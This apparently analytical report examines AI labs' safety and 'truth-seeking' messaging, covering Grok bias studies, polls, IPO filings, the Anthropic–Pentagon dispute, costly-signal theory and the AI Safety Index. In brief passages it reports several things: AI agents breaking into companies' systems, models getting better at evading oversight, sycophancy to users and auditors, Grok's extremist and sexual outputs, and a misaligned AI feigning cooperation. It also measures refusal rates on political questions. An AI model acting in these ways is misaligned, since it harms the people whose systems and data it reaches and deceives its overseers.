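Musk praised Grok as the only model that "doesn't equivocate" about stolen land, and called the others "weak sauce". But ChatGPT and Claude did eventually answer the question, and Musk disagreed with their answer, so he was objecting to their slant, although he described it as evasion.

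None of the three questions has a purely factual answer. Whether land is stolen depends on what counts as theft between nations, and whether a military strike was right is a moral judgment. By the rule Musk gave in 2023, the best replies explained how the answer depends on a person's assumptions. xAI gave Grok 4 a similar instruction in 2025, allowing it to ignore a demand for a partisan answer or a fixed format and pursue "a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". A year later the company advertised one-word answers that all favoured the president's side.

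The claim to be the *only* such model was also doubtful. According to the same article, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, had ranked Gemini least biased in early 2025, with Grok a close second.

### Measuring Grok's politics

A few screenshots can't establish a chatbot's political leaning, because its answers vary and people can pick questions that produce the result they want. Most of the larger tests researchers have run place Grok to the right of its competitors.

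The New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, to Grok under xAI's successive system prompts, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later changes brought Grok closer to neutral again. The test shows that a company can easily shift a chatbot's politics without retraining it, but only imprecisely.

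*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used role play to try to draw out the values of eight models across 20 scenarios, such as a friend's reaction when a city declares itself a sanctuary for migrants. Each scenario had four stages, with increasing pressure on the model to take a side. Three judge models (Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-3.7-Sonnet) scored the responses from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Claude was also among the models tested.

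To check these judges, Khetan and Khetan also gave them a deliberately balanced response. The judges scored it at +15.5, so zero is probably not the true centre of the scale. The last column below gives each model's score relative to the balanced response rather than to zero.

| Model | Average score | Distance from the balanced response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok | −7.8 | 23.3 to the right |
| Claude | 24.8 | 9.3 to the left |
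| Qwen (base) | 25.7 | 10.2 to the left |
| Qwen (instruction-tuned) | 26.1 | 10.6 to the left |
| Gemini | 28.4 | 12.9 to the left |
| GPT | 29.1 | 13.6 to the left |
| DeepSeek | 37.3 | 21.8 to the left |
| Llama | 38.6 | 23.1 to the left |

Grok is the most neutral of the eight models if zero is taken as the centre, and its slight lean to the right could be due to chance. But when the models are compared with the balanced sample response instead, Claude is the closest to the centre and Grok is about as far from it as Llama, the most liberal model. One sample response is too little to settle where the centre lies, so the study supports xAI's claim that Grok is different much better than its claim that Grok is neutral. Grok's scores also varied far more between scenarios than those of most other models, and it scored highest for moral certainty.

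The same pattern appears in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which scores six models' positions on 107 proposals from Sweden's 2026 election from −2 (against) to +2 (for). Grok's positions resembled the other models' least. It favoured deporting people immediately for minor offences (+1.43, compared with an average of +0.63 for the other five) and imprisoning children (+1.40 compared with +0.63). It opposed a third legal gender (−0.46), which the others supported (+0.83). On crime and immigration, the supposedly woke models took the same side as Grok, but less strongly.

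Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) is the most informative test of xAI's brand because it measures slant and refusals separately. Timoneda preregistered the study and held 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants. In most of them, the user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. An answer counted as a refusal if the assistant described both sides and gave no view of its own. Two AI judges scored the answers, and Timoneda compared a sample of their scores with a human's.

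When asked whether abortion should be legal, Grok 4.3 refused to answer 85% of the time, compared with 7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 92% for Claude and 100% for Google's open model Gemma. When Grok did answer, it leaned right. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its answers averaged close to 0 for strongly conservative users and about 4 for strongly liberal ones. GPT-5.5 leaned left, averaging about 5 and 8 for the same groups. On this topic, ChatGPT was the better product for users who object to "woke" AI because it dodges questions.

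Grok also yielded more than the other models to people who doubted climate change, although the evidence for it is strong. On the harmless question of whether pineapple belongs on pizza, it moved furthest towards the user's preference. Neither behaviour is consistent with seeking only the truth. On abortion, Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives, while the newer version accommodated only conservatives.

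Grok's abortion averages rest on only 122 answers because it refused so often. An audit can also influence a chatbot's answers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* found that six models, not including Grok, gave much more right-leaning answers when the questioner seemed to be a conservative Republican. Some of the left-wing slant that researchers report may therefore come from models tailoring their answers to a presumed researcher.

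Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes and xAI launched in October 2025 as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia, avoids that problem because everyone reads the same article. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. Grokipedia's article read as if a more conservative author had written it for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats. The researchers concluded that Grokipedia makes the most conservative politicians' biographies more conservative and the most liberal politicians' biographies more liberal, rather than simply favouring one party. They also found no extra slant for Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money, which is evidence against the suspicion that he uses Grokipedia to reward allies.

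### SpaceX, Anthropic and the best model for the job

Musk said in 2023 that xAI could give controversial answers because, unlike Microsoft and Google's parent company, it was not publicly traded and did not have their incentives. He also suggested that any verified human who wanted a vote on the company's future should have one, perhaps for $10. SpaceX took over xAI on 2 February 2026 and then sold its own shares to the public. In its prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), SpaceX warned buyers that Musk would be able to control any matter requiring shareholder approval.

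SpaceX's prospectus contains xAI's most formal definition of its slogan, describing truth-seeking as "the active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality", grounded in evidence, logic, data and first principles. This describes an effort, so Grok could be wrong very often without making the statement false. The definition appears alongside discussion of scientific discovery and competitive advantage, and does not include the old argument that a curious AI would spare humanity.

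SpaceX also told investors that access to posts on X makes Grok better at finding the truth, because the posts supply current information and "diverse viewpoints". Musk had said in 2023 that truth "is not a popularity contest", and the replies to one of his own requests on X support that. In June 2025 he asked users for facts that were politically incorrect but true, to help train Grok. Czopek found that the replies included the false claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man.

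Musk's view of his rivals changed in the summer of 2026. After SpaceX disclosed that it was renting a competitor some of the large computing facilities it had built to train Grok, he said he would "never give up" but conceded that "whether it is the best remains to be seen", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026). In July he said of Anthropic, "I was clearly wrong", and wrote that no company had released a model as good as its Mythos and Fable models, as Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*.

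On 7 October Musk announced that Grok Bot, an app whose AI agents carry out tasks on their own computers, would no longer run only on SpaceX's models but would use "the best back end model for any given task", including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Constantin (2026) notes in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* that he did not say which tasks would go to which model.

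Earlier that year his company had described Claude as lobotomised. The two statements can be reconciled on commercial grounds, since a customer who wants an agent to book flights or write software doesn't care what it thinks about stolen land. SpaceX could keep political questions for Grok and send the rest elsewhere. The safety argument is harder to reconcile with his decision. If training an AI to be politically correct is "incredibly dangerous", using such an AI as an agent that acts by itself is especially risky. Musk might answer that the danger begins only with superintelligence, but he has not done so. His decision suggests that he now regards "woke" models as irritating but useful, rather than as early versions of a dangerous AI like HAL.

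### Who the message is for

Grok's most immediate audience is on X, where anyone can tag the chatbot under a post and ask whether it is true. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 169,137 such requests and Grok's replies. Most people asked only once, and more than half of the requests were in languages other than English. One-time users were more likely to want something verified, while returning users were more likely to be debating. "Truth-seeking" is a good slogan for a service that people use to settle arguments, but it also makes every scandal more damaging, because Grok can settle an argument only if both sides accept its answer.

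xAI's use of "woke" is aimed at conservatives. Many of them have good reason to think that other chatbots lean against them, and xAI offers them one that does not. Katie Miller, a podcaster and former adviser to Musk's government cost-cutting project, called truth-seeking Grok's "best feature". But this group may judge Grok's honesty by how often it agrees with them. Musk has also pushed xAI toward agreeing with conservatives by complaining publicly when he found Grok's answers too liberal.

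People who are tired of refusals overlap with conservatives but want something different. Some want plain answers about politics, others want dark fiction or sexual images, and the slogan about the universe doesn't matter to many of them. The relaxed modes serve those who want the fiction and images, but Timoneda's results suggest that xAI has done less for those who want plain answers about politics.

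The newest audience is federal agencies, to which SpaceX sells a version of its models called xAI Gov. Its slogan now matches the wording of their purchasing rules. Publishing Grok's system prompts also helps, because Trump's order accepts such disclosure as evidence of compliance. But the rules apply to Grok as much as to its rivals. xAI told Grok to be politically incorrect less than three weeks before Trump signed the order, and a similar change today could put a contract at risk. Miller was promoting Grok for military use. She wrote that it was clearly the AI "our military should be using" for split-second decisions, and the order allows exceptions to its principles for national security systems.

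## Which audiences respond to which message

xAI aims its attacks on "woke" AI at conservatives, but Republicans already think better of most AI companies than Democrats do, including some that Musk calls woke. Axios (2026) reported in May that Republicans scored OpenAI 12 points higher than Democrats did in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of the reputations of well-known US companies. Two years earlier the gap was one point. Axios suggests that President Trump's embrace of AI may have reassured people in his party, which has little to do with how any lab talks about danger.

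Politics, products and news coverage all affect what people think of a lab, so a good rating doesn't prove that the lab's safety message worked. To prove that, a researcher would have to show the message to some people and not others, then compare their answers. None of the figures below come from such an experiment.

### The public and consumers

Most Americans know too little about the labs to compare them. In its *Focus Poll* (2026), Slingshot Strategies asked people whether they had strong feelings about xAI, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir, Anthropic or Google. Most who answered in May had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart.

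People know AI products better than the companies that make them. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) of 1,690 adults, 90% had heard of ChatGPT, 83% of Gemini, and 51% each of Claude and Grok. When Caltech researchers asked registered voters about the companies, 74% were aware of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic, and only 15% of xAI. Verasight listed Grok as "Grok (xAI / Elon Musk)", and Musk's name probably raised its figure.

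*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on trust. Laughlin's employer, the polling company Morning Consult, asks people how much they trust a brand to do the right thing, with the options "a lot", "some", "not much" and "not at all". The percentages are for US adults in March and April 2026. Net trust is the share who trust a brand minus the share who don't.

| Brand | Trust a lot or some | Trust not much or not at all | Don't know or no opinion | Change in net trust, April 2025 to April 2026 |
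| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 38 | 15 | 47 | +6.0 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37 | 16 | 47 | −0.6 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 23 | 44 | −2.2 |
| Anthropic | 17 | 9 | 73 | +1.4 |
| xAI | about 9 | 11 | 80 | −5.5 |

Nearly three-quarters of adults had no opinion of Anthropic, even though its fight with the Trump administration had been in the news in February. Among people who had an opinion, 72% trusted Gemini, 70% Copilot, 65% Anthropic, 58% OpenAI and about 45% xAI. Gemini and Copilot probably benefit from belonging to Google and Microsoft, whose products most people have used for years. Laughlin doesn't explain how Morning Consult recruits its respondents, so small differences between brands may not be meaningful.

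Other comparisons in his report also suggest that trust depends more on the product and the country than on slogans. Net trust in ChatGPT was 18 points in the United States, about twice net trust in OpenAI. Across 28 countries, net trust in ChatGPT ranged from 3 points in Canada to 80 in Nigeria, although OpenAI publishes the same safety statements in both countries.

xAI had the largest fall of the ten brands. Between April 2025 and April 2026, Grok praised Hitler, and its sexual images led to investigations. These scandals may explain the fall, but the AI search company Perplexity had nothing like Grok's Hitler posts and fell almost as far, by 5.4 points.

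#### What people worry about

Warnings about human extinction don't match most people's main worries. Morning Consult asked 1,048 adults on 6 May 2026 which statements about US AI companies they agreed with. Only 20% agreed that the companies' products posed a real risk of ending human civilisation, while 39% agreed that people had used the products to spread misinformation and 38% that the products threatened jobs. A third thought AI companies dismissed or downplayed legitimate concerns, and just 13% thought they were sincerely interested in limiting the harm their products do.

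About two-thirds of adults nevertheless told Pew Research Center in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly (The Next Web, 2026). In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64% held a similar view in an AP-NORC poll. The two pollsters may have worded their questions differently, but the share seems to have changed very little. Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Altman and Amodei addressed the UN. Most of the public already thought AI was moving too fast before the labs' leaders took up that view.

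The word "responsible" doesn't seem to have convinced many people either. When Morning Consult asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly, net trust in AI companies (the share who trusted them minus the share who didn't) was −14 points. It was +11 among people earning more than $100,000 and −22 among those earning under $50,000. Anthropic's own survey found that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% chose making the companies legally liable for harm and 44% chose putting safety before growth. Anthropic has an interest in the finding about safety, but the demand for liability applies to it as much as to its rivals.

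#### Use, party and Musk

Consumers also use chatbots from companies they distrust. Morning Consult found that chatbot use rose from 31% of adults in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, while trust in AI brands fell during the last six months of that period. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults from its randomly sampled panel between 17 and 23 February 2026 and found that 44% had used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 8% Grok and 6% Claude (*ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, 2026). Claude, made by the lab with the strongest safety brand, was one of the least used chatbots just before the lab's dispute with the government became national news. A repeat of the survey could show whether Claude has gained users since, but better models might also explain any gain.

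An open poll on X would be a poor substitute for a representative survey. Suppose Musk asked his followers which chatbot was the most honest, and all of Grok's users chose Grok while nobody else did. If Grok's users were 20 times as likely as other adults to see the poll and vote, Grok would get about 63% of the votes, although only 8% of adults use it. More votes wouldn't fix this, because the poll would still reach the wrong mix of people.

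Republicans and Democrats are about equally familiar with ChatGPT, which is weak evidence that the charge of being "woke" hasn't put conservatives off it. EMI Research Solutions' *Who Knows Generative AI* reports familiarity of 43% among Democrats and 42% among Republicans. Familiarity isn't use, so figures for the use of each chatbot by party would be much better evidence. Morning Consult's trust figures also count against xAI's theory, though they are only an average for ten AI brands. Net trust was 18.8 points among Republicans, 10.9 among Democrats and 5.9 among independents.

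Among people Slingshot Strategies questioned, opinions of Grok seemed to depend less on the chatbot than on how they already felt about Musk. Some conservatives may therefore like Grok because they like Musk, and would still like it if it had a different slogan.

Anthropic came 15th of 100 companies in the Axios Harris ranking, and OpenAI came 68th. Anthropic's scores from Republicans and Democrats differed by only one point. The Harris Poll collected about 325 ratings per company, from people who said they were at least somewhat familiar with that company. Anthropic's raters were therefore a minority who had taken an interest in AI, and splitting them by party leaves small groups.

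The Pentagon dispute became public during Slingshot Strategies' interviews, which ran from 13 February to 3 March. Many of the people who talked about the dispute saw the government's blacklisting of Anthropic as proof that the company had done the right thing. A 79-year-old Democrat in Kansas said she would be "more interested in using Claude because of their ethics". She was responding directly to a safety message, though only describing what she might do.

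### Business customers

In the best survey evidence on business customers, from the Futurum Group, most organisations named reliability as their main difficulty with generative AI. Business customers' spending in the summer of 2026 suggests the same priority. If they punished careless labs, Anthropic should have gained at OpenAI's expense after the Hugging Face break-in in July.

Anthropic struggled in the third quarter compared with OpenAI, according to Mowshowitz. Its revenue still grew by nearly half in three months, but that was slow by its standards. He blames a period of weaker practical quality in its models, data-retention problems with its Fable model and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. All of these concern how well a product works for the customer. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's models had also broken into real companies' systems during tests, and large customers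 can't change suppliers overnight. But there is no sign in it that customers moved their money to the lab with the stronger safety brand.

Warnings about catastrophic risk may still matter to business customers because they relate to more ordinary concerns. An agent that escapes its developer's test environment could also misuse a customer's passwords. Insurance is another concern, since a company that relies on AI agents would want to know who would pay for any damage. Nolan cites Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

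A strong safety stance can make a supplier look less reliable. Anthropic told investors that its fight with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra contract protections. A bank might admire the company's principles and still worry that a government order could interrupt the service.

Companies also do business with labs whose values they have publicly attacked. Musk once called Anthropic "evil" and said it hated Western civilisation. Gizmodo's *'MechaHitler' Is SpaceX's Problem Now* reports that SpaceX has since agreed to rent Anthropic computing power for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

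### Recruits

Researchers are the most likely to have read a lab's safety statements closely, and some have chosen employers because of them. Jan Leike publicly criticized OpenAI's priorities when he left for Anthropic. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic for its reputation and quit over safety concerns within months. Alex Turner left Google after opposing its Pentagon contract. A safety message can attract researchers, but they may leave if they think the lab has broken its word.

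The public record probably exaggerates how often researchers leave labs on principle, because someone who resigns over safety often publishes a letter, while someone who leaves for higher pay usually does so quietly. Counts of moves between labs would help, but a researcher who goes from OpenAI to Anthropic may be drawn by its shares as much as by its values. The best test would be whether people accept a lower offer from the lab they consider safer.

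Nolan describes a culture clash at Anthropic involving both effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good it can, and people hoping to profit from the share sale. In its registration statement, Anthropic creates a class of shares for employees other than the co-founders, with votes on a few matters and no financial value. Mowshowitz reads the rules as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects most of the board. Employees' beliefs about safety could therefore affect how the company is run.

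xAI's case is less clear. Bloomberg Government reports that SOC Investment Group, which had criticised SpaceX's prospectus, wanted to know whether the company should reduce the value of xAI in its accounts after many staff left. The departures were serious enough to worry some investors, but they don't reveal whether "truth-seeking" had lost its appeal or people had simply found better jobs.

### Investors

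In the documents they filed before selling shares in 2026, SpaceX and Anthropic both repeated their safety messages and listed ways they might fail to live up to them.

| Subject | Public message | Warning to investors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | Musk calls Grok "maximally truth-seeking" | Its "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes could produce "misinformation or deceptive outputs" |
| Sexual images | Musk says Grok can make whatever an R-rated film can show | They could bring lawsuits, regulators and a backlash from users or advertisers |
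| Safety record | Amodei says Anthropic has the best record in the industry | Four of its models got into real companies' systems, and its models are getting better at evading oversight |
| Safety and speed | Anthropic wants labs to race to be the most careful | Its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures |

The warnings about Grok come from Gizmodo's article and PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk*. SpaceX had already suffered some of these consequences. By December 2025 it had set aside $530 million for possible court losses, some of which could go toward complaints about Grok's sexual images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. SpaceX also warned that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into the images, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive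 AI imagery may hurt* (2026).

Anthropic's warnings are much longer. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors, against 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Length is a poor measure of danger, since few people consider quantum computing an existential threat. The admission in the last row of the table is more informative, and it matches what Anthropic's critics have said for years. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on building the best models, and that their abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

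The company was also less ambitious in the filing than in its public calls to slow frontier AI development. According to Mowshowitz, it committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company but made the rest of its proposal depend on other labs joining. He adds that it described AI that helps build better AI as central to its business plan and said it would lose to its rivals without such AI.

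US securities law requires a company to disclose significant risks to people who buy its shares, as The Jerusalem Post notes, but nobody has to list a product's faults in an advertisement. This is the main reason filings differ from slogans. A company has good reason to be boastful on a recruiting page and gloomy in a prospectus, so the contrast doesn't prove that either is a lie.

The law also determines whose losses a prospectus covers. If Grok makes an abusive image of a real person, the victim suffers most, but the prospectus covers the fine, the lawsuit and the lost advertisers. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic told the rest of the public very little about the risks they face. He thinks AI companies should have to publish a second prospectus for the public.

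Before the filing, The State of AI predicted that Anthropic would have trouble choosing its words. If it described the danger as its own staff do, people suing the company could quote the document against it. If it played the danger down, a senior safety researcher who had spoken publicly about it would seem to contradict the filing. Anthropic reported that there are concerns about catastrophe, including "within our organization", which made the danger sound like a belief that certain people hold.

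Anthropic's safety brand doesn't seem to have put investors off. They valued the company at $965 billion in May, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and Nolan put it at $1 trillion after it went public. Its expected value on prediction markets fell by about 4% after it announced its third-quarter revenue, but those traders were reacting to growth. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would be worth without its safety brand, and SSI's investors, who funded a plan with no product, are too unusual a group to show how much such a brand affects a company's value.

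### Governments

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it, and a limit that reassures a regulator can put off a buyer. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wouldn't lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government responded with Trump's order to federal agencies and the supply-chain designation.

The government's argument is about who should decide. Congress and the courts set limits on surveillance and weapons, and voters can remove officials who abuse their powers, but not Amodei. Soldiers also need to know that their software will work. A commander who has planned an operation around a model can't have its maker decide halfway through that the task breaks its terms of use.

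Anthropic's argument starts from the difference between what is lawful and what is safe. Legislators wrote most surveillance law before a machine could read and connect records about millions of people, so "any lawful purpose" could include things they never considered. The company that built a model also knows a good deal about its mistakes, and may be right that the model can't be trusted to choose targets alone. Private companies can normally decline work, and a dissatisfied government can buy from someone else, but this government went much further by ordering every agency to stop using Claude.

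In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. But in September a divided appeals court panel upheld the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Both rulings concern what the government may do to a supplier, not whether the limits themselves were wise.

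The refusal exposed Anthropic to more than lost sales. According to Stanciuc, the company's filing lists possible investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions. Anthropic still expects to keep speaking out about AI policy. The dispute doesn't seem to have stopped its growth, since by May it was earning revenue at a rate of $47 billion a year, up from about $1 billion at the start of 2025. But it might have grown faster without the dispute, and the federal government was never among its largest sources of work.

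Federal records for 2025 named a supplier for more than 400 uses of AI, according to a Reuters review cited by Gizmodo. OpenAI was involved in 234, Google in 33, Anthropic in 26 and xAI in three. Those records predate the dispute. By these figures, xAI had gained little by the end of that year from the July 2025 order that made "truth-seeking" a condition of federal contracts. xAI does have a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and it later received approval for use in classified military systems. Its looser rules may suit a military buyer, but regulators in several countries are investigating what Grok produced under them.

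### Messages and audiences compared

The last column of the table shows how strong the evidence is about each audience's response. None of this evidence establishes that the message caused the response.

| Lab | Message | Audience it suits | Audience it risks losing | How good the evidence is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | AI should benefit everyone and stay under people's control | Consumers and civilian agencies | Recruits who think its conduct falls short | Good on use of ChatGPT; individual cases on recruits |
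| Google DeepMind | AI should be bold and responsible | Regulators, and consumers who already trust Google | Recruits who oppose military work | Fairly good on trust in Gemini; one well-documented resignation |
| SSI | One safe product, with no commercial distractions | Researchers and patient investors | Governments and the public, who have nothing to judge | Good on money raised; little on anything else |
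| Microsoft AI | AI should serve people and remain subordinate | Business customers who want control | People who want AI's own interests considered | Fairly good on trust in Copilot; almost none on "humanist" |
| xAI | Grok seeks the truth and rivals are "woke" | People who already like Musk | Advertisers, regulators and people who dislike him | Fairly good on distrust; weak on whether conservatives prefer Grok |
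| Anthropic | The danger is serious, so some uses are off limits | Safety-minded recruits and people who follow AI | The US military and parts of the safety movement | Strong on the Pentagon; moderate on reputation; individual cases on recruits |

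## What a safety claim tells its audience

Few people in a lab's audience can check what happens inside it. A recruit reads an essay, a bank reads a sales document and a senator hears testimony. These messages are informative only if a careless lab would not have sent the same ones.

### When a signal separates careful labs from careless ones

The economist Michael Spence studied the same problem in 1973, using the example of job applicants. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can see a degree. As *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) summarises his result, the degree is good evidence only if earning it is so much harder for less able applicants that they have no reason to pretend. Biologists explain some animal behaviour in a similar way. A gazelle that sees a predator may leap high into the air. According to *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024), this wastes energy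 but shows that the gazelle could outrun the predator, which is then less likely to chase it.

For an AI lab, the condition is:

cost to a careful lab < benefit of being believed < cost to a careless lab

Suppose, using invented numbers, that being believed is worth 10 to any lab in extra sales, better recruits and lighter regulation. A slogan costs nothing. A pause in training costs any lab 4 in lost time, whether the lab is careful or careless. An independent audit with published results costs a careful lab 2, mostly in fees and staff time. It costs a careless lab 15, because it would have to repair years of neglect before it could pass.

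| Signal | Cost to careful lab | Cost to careless lab | Careful lab's net gain | Careless lab's net gain | Who sends it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slogan | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | Both |
| Pause | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | Both |
| Published independent audit | 2 | 15 | 8 | −5 | Only the careful lab |

If an audience thinks a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless, then of the slogan, the pause and the audit, only the audit should change its mind. The slogan shouldn't, because either kind of lab could easily say it. The pause shouldn't either, even though pausing is expensive, because a careless lab would gain by pausing too.

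A sacrifice made for safety does not by itself show that a lab is careful. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are evidence of care only to the extent that a careless lab would have lost more by pausing than a careful one, and outsiders have no good way to measure that difference.

An audit can also stop being informative if careless labs find it worthwhile to pass. If being believed became worth 20, a careless lab would pay the 15 too. That would be good if it spent the money on fixing its problems, because it would then be more careful. Making the audit easier would be worse. If a lab could choose the auditor and decide what the auditor may publish, passing might cost a careless lab only 5, and every lab would have a good report to show.

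*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* describes how a badly aligned AI system could seem cooperative by often asking people for guidance, but only on decisions where their answer would make little difference to it. A lab could similarly invite outsiders to test only what it already does well.

### Promises and the price of breaking them

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender would suffer a loss if it backed down. It describes four kinds. "Tying hands" means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. Sunk costs are incurred at the start, such as the price of a testing facility. Instalment costs fall due later, such as the expense of continued verification. Reducible costs are also incurred at the start, but the sender can recover them over time, as a lab might if research on interpreting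 its models also improved its products.

A promise to stop training if a model becomes too dangerous can distinguish careful labs from careless ones, because a careless lab expects to break the promise and be penalized. But this works only if someone penalizes labs that break it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One of the index's expert graders wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− between the last two editions.

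*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models an AI race in which developers can promise one another to act safely. A developer that refuses to promise can take risks without punishment, which the paper calls "honest" unsafe behaviour. One that promises and then takes risks is "dishonest" and may face a penalty from the rival that kept its word or from an outside body such as the European Union. Real labs have avoided breaking a promise by rewriting it first, as Google did when it dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance.

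### Mixed motives and labs that change

Most labs are careful about some dangers and careless about others, but the signalling model sorts them into careful and careless. Parents would learn nothing about how a company's chatbot treats teenagers from a good audit of its defences against bioweapon requests. The people who run a lab may also want both safety and sales, so a single decision can serve both aims, and there may be no single real reason for it.

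Audiences also have to guess what a signal costs the company that sends it. CSET warns that companies may think about these costs differently from governments, and that signals can be accidental. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it lost government work but gained admirers, and it may not have known in advance which effect would be larger.

The model also depends on a lab staying the same. An audit describes a lab on the day of the inspection, and a new chief executive, a shortage of money or a rival's breakthrough could make it out of date within months. The meaning of a signal can change too, as *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) points out. Publishing a safety framework was probably better evidence about a lab when few labs had one than it is now that laws increasingly require one.

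*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* suggests paying less attention to commitments and more to the signals that organisations give off while "going about their business". For AI labs, these might include how they lobby, how they respond to accidents and which teams lose staff first. These signals are harder to fake because labs don't produce them for an audience, although they will start to once people are watching.

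### The AI Safety Index

The most widely reported attempt to compare labs' conduct is the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from advanced AI, started it in late 2024 and now publishes it about twice a year. Its staff gather evidence from company documents, research papers, news reports, safety tests and a questionnaire. Outside experts, seven of them in the latest edition, then grade each company from A+ to F in up to six areas:

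- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

The experts decide for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence within an area. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, on a scale where C is 2.0 and A is 4.0. The July 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

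| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64), 1st | C+ (2.67), 1st | C+ (2.66), 1st |
| OpenAI | C (2.10), 2nd | C+ (2.31), 2nd | C (2.28), 2nd |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76), 3rd | C (2.08), 3rd | C (2.01), 3rd |
| xAI | D (1.23), 4th | D (1.17), 4th | F (0.65), 7th |
| Meta | D (1.06), 5th | D (1.10), 6th | D+ (1.32), 4th |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62), 6th | D (1.12), 5th | D− (0.88), 5th |
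| DeepSeek | F (0.37), 7th | D (1.02), 7th | F (0.47), 8th |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− (0.98), 8th | D− (0.87), 6th |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33), 9th |

The top three have kept their places throughout. OpenAI's grade most recently fell from C+ to C, but its score fell by only 0.03 points. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half, so small differences near the bottom deserve little weight. The panel and the list of 33 to 37 indicators also changed slightly each time.

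xAI's drop of 0.52 points is too large to dismiss in the same way. Its grade for current harms was already an F in December. It lost most ground in governance, where it went from D to F, and in information sharing, where it went from C to D. It also failed to return the questionnaire for the first time. The experts saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and they could not find any procedure that would connect a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

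Anthropic's lead is clear but modest, and it is smallest in existential safety, the area Anthropic warns about most strongly. This category covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people. Anthropic got a D+, the same as OpenAI, and no company scored higher. One expert called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another accused companies of "safety-washing" because they market their products as safer than others when the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

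The panel also found, in evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, the one signal that works in the example above. OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid the outsiders who tested their models, and OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing took place only after its own staff had been using a model widely. Anthropic's framework promises third-party audits, and the institute also points to a new Illinois law with independent audit requirements. Once every lab must be audited, agreeing to an audit will prove nothing, so audiences will have to read the results.

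The Index does not cover Microsoft or SSI. The institute chooses companies mainly by their models' position on Arena, a public leaderboard. SSI has no model to rank, so it has never received a grade.

### Who sets the criteria?

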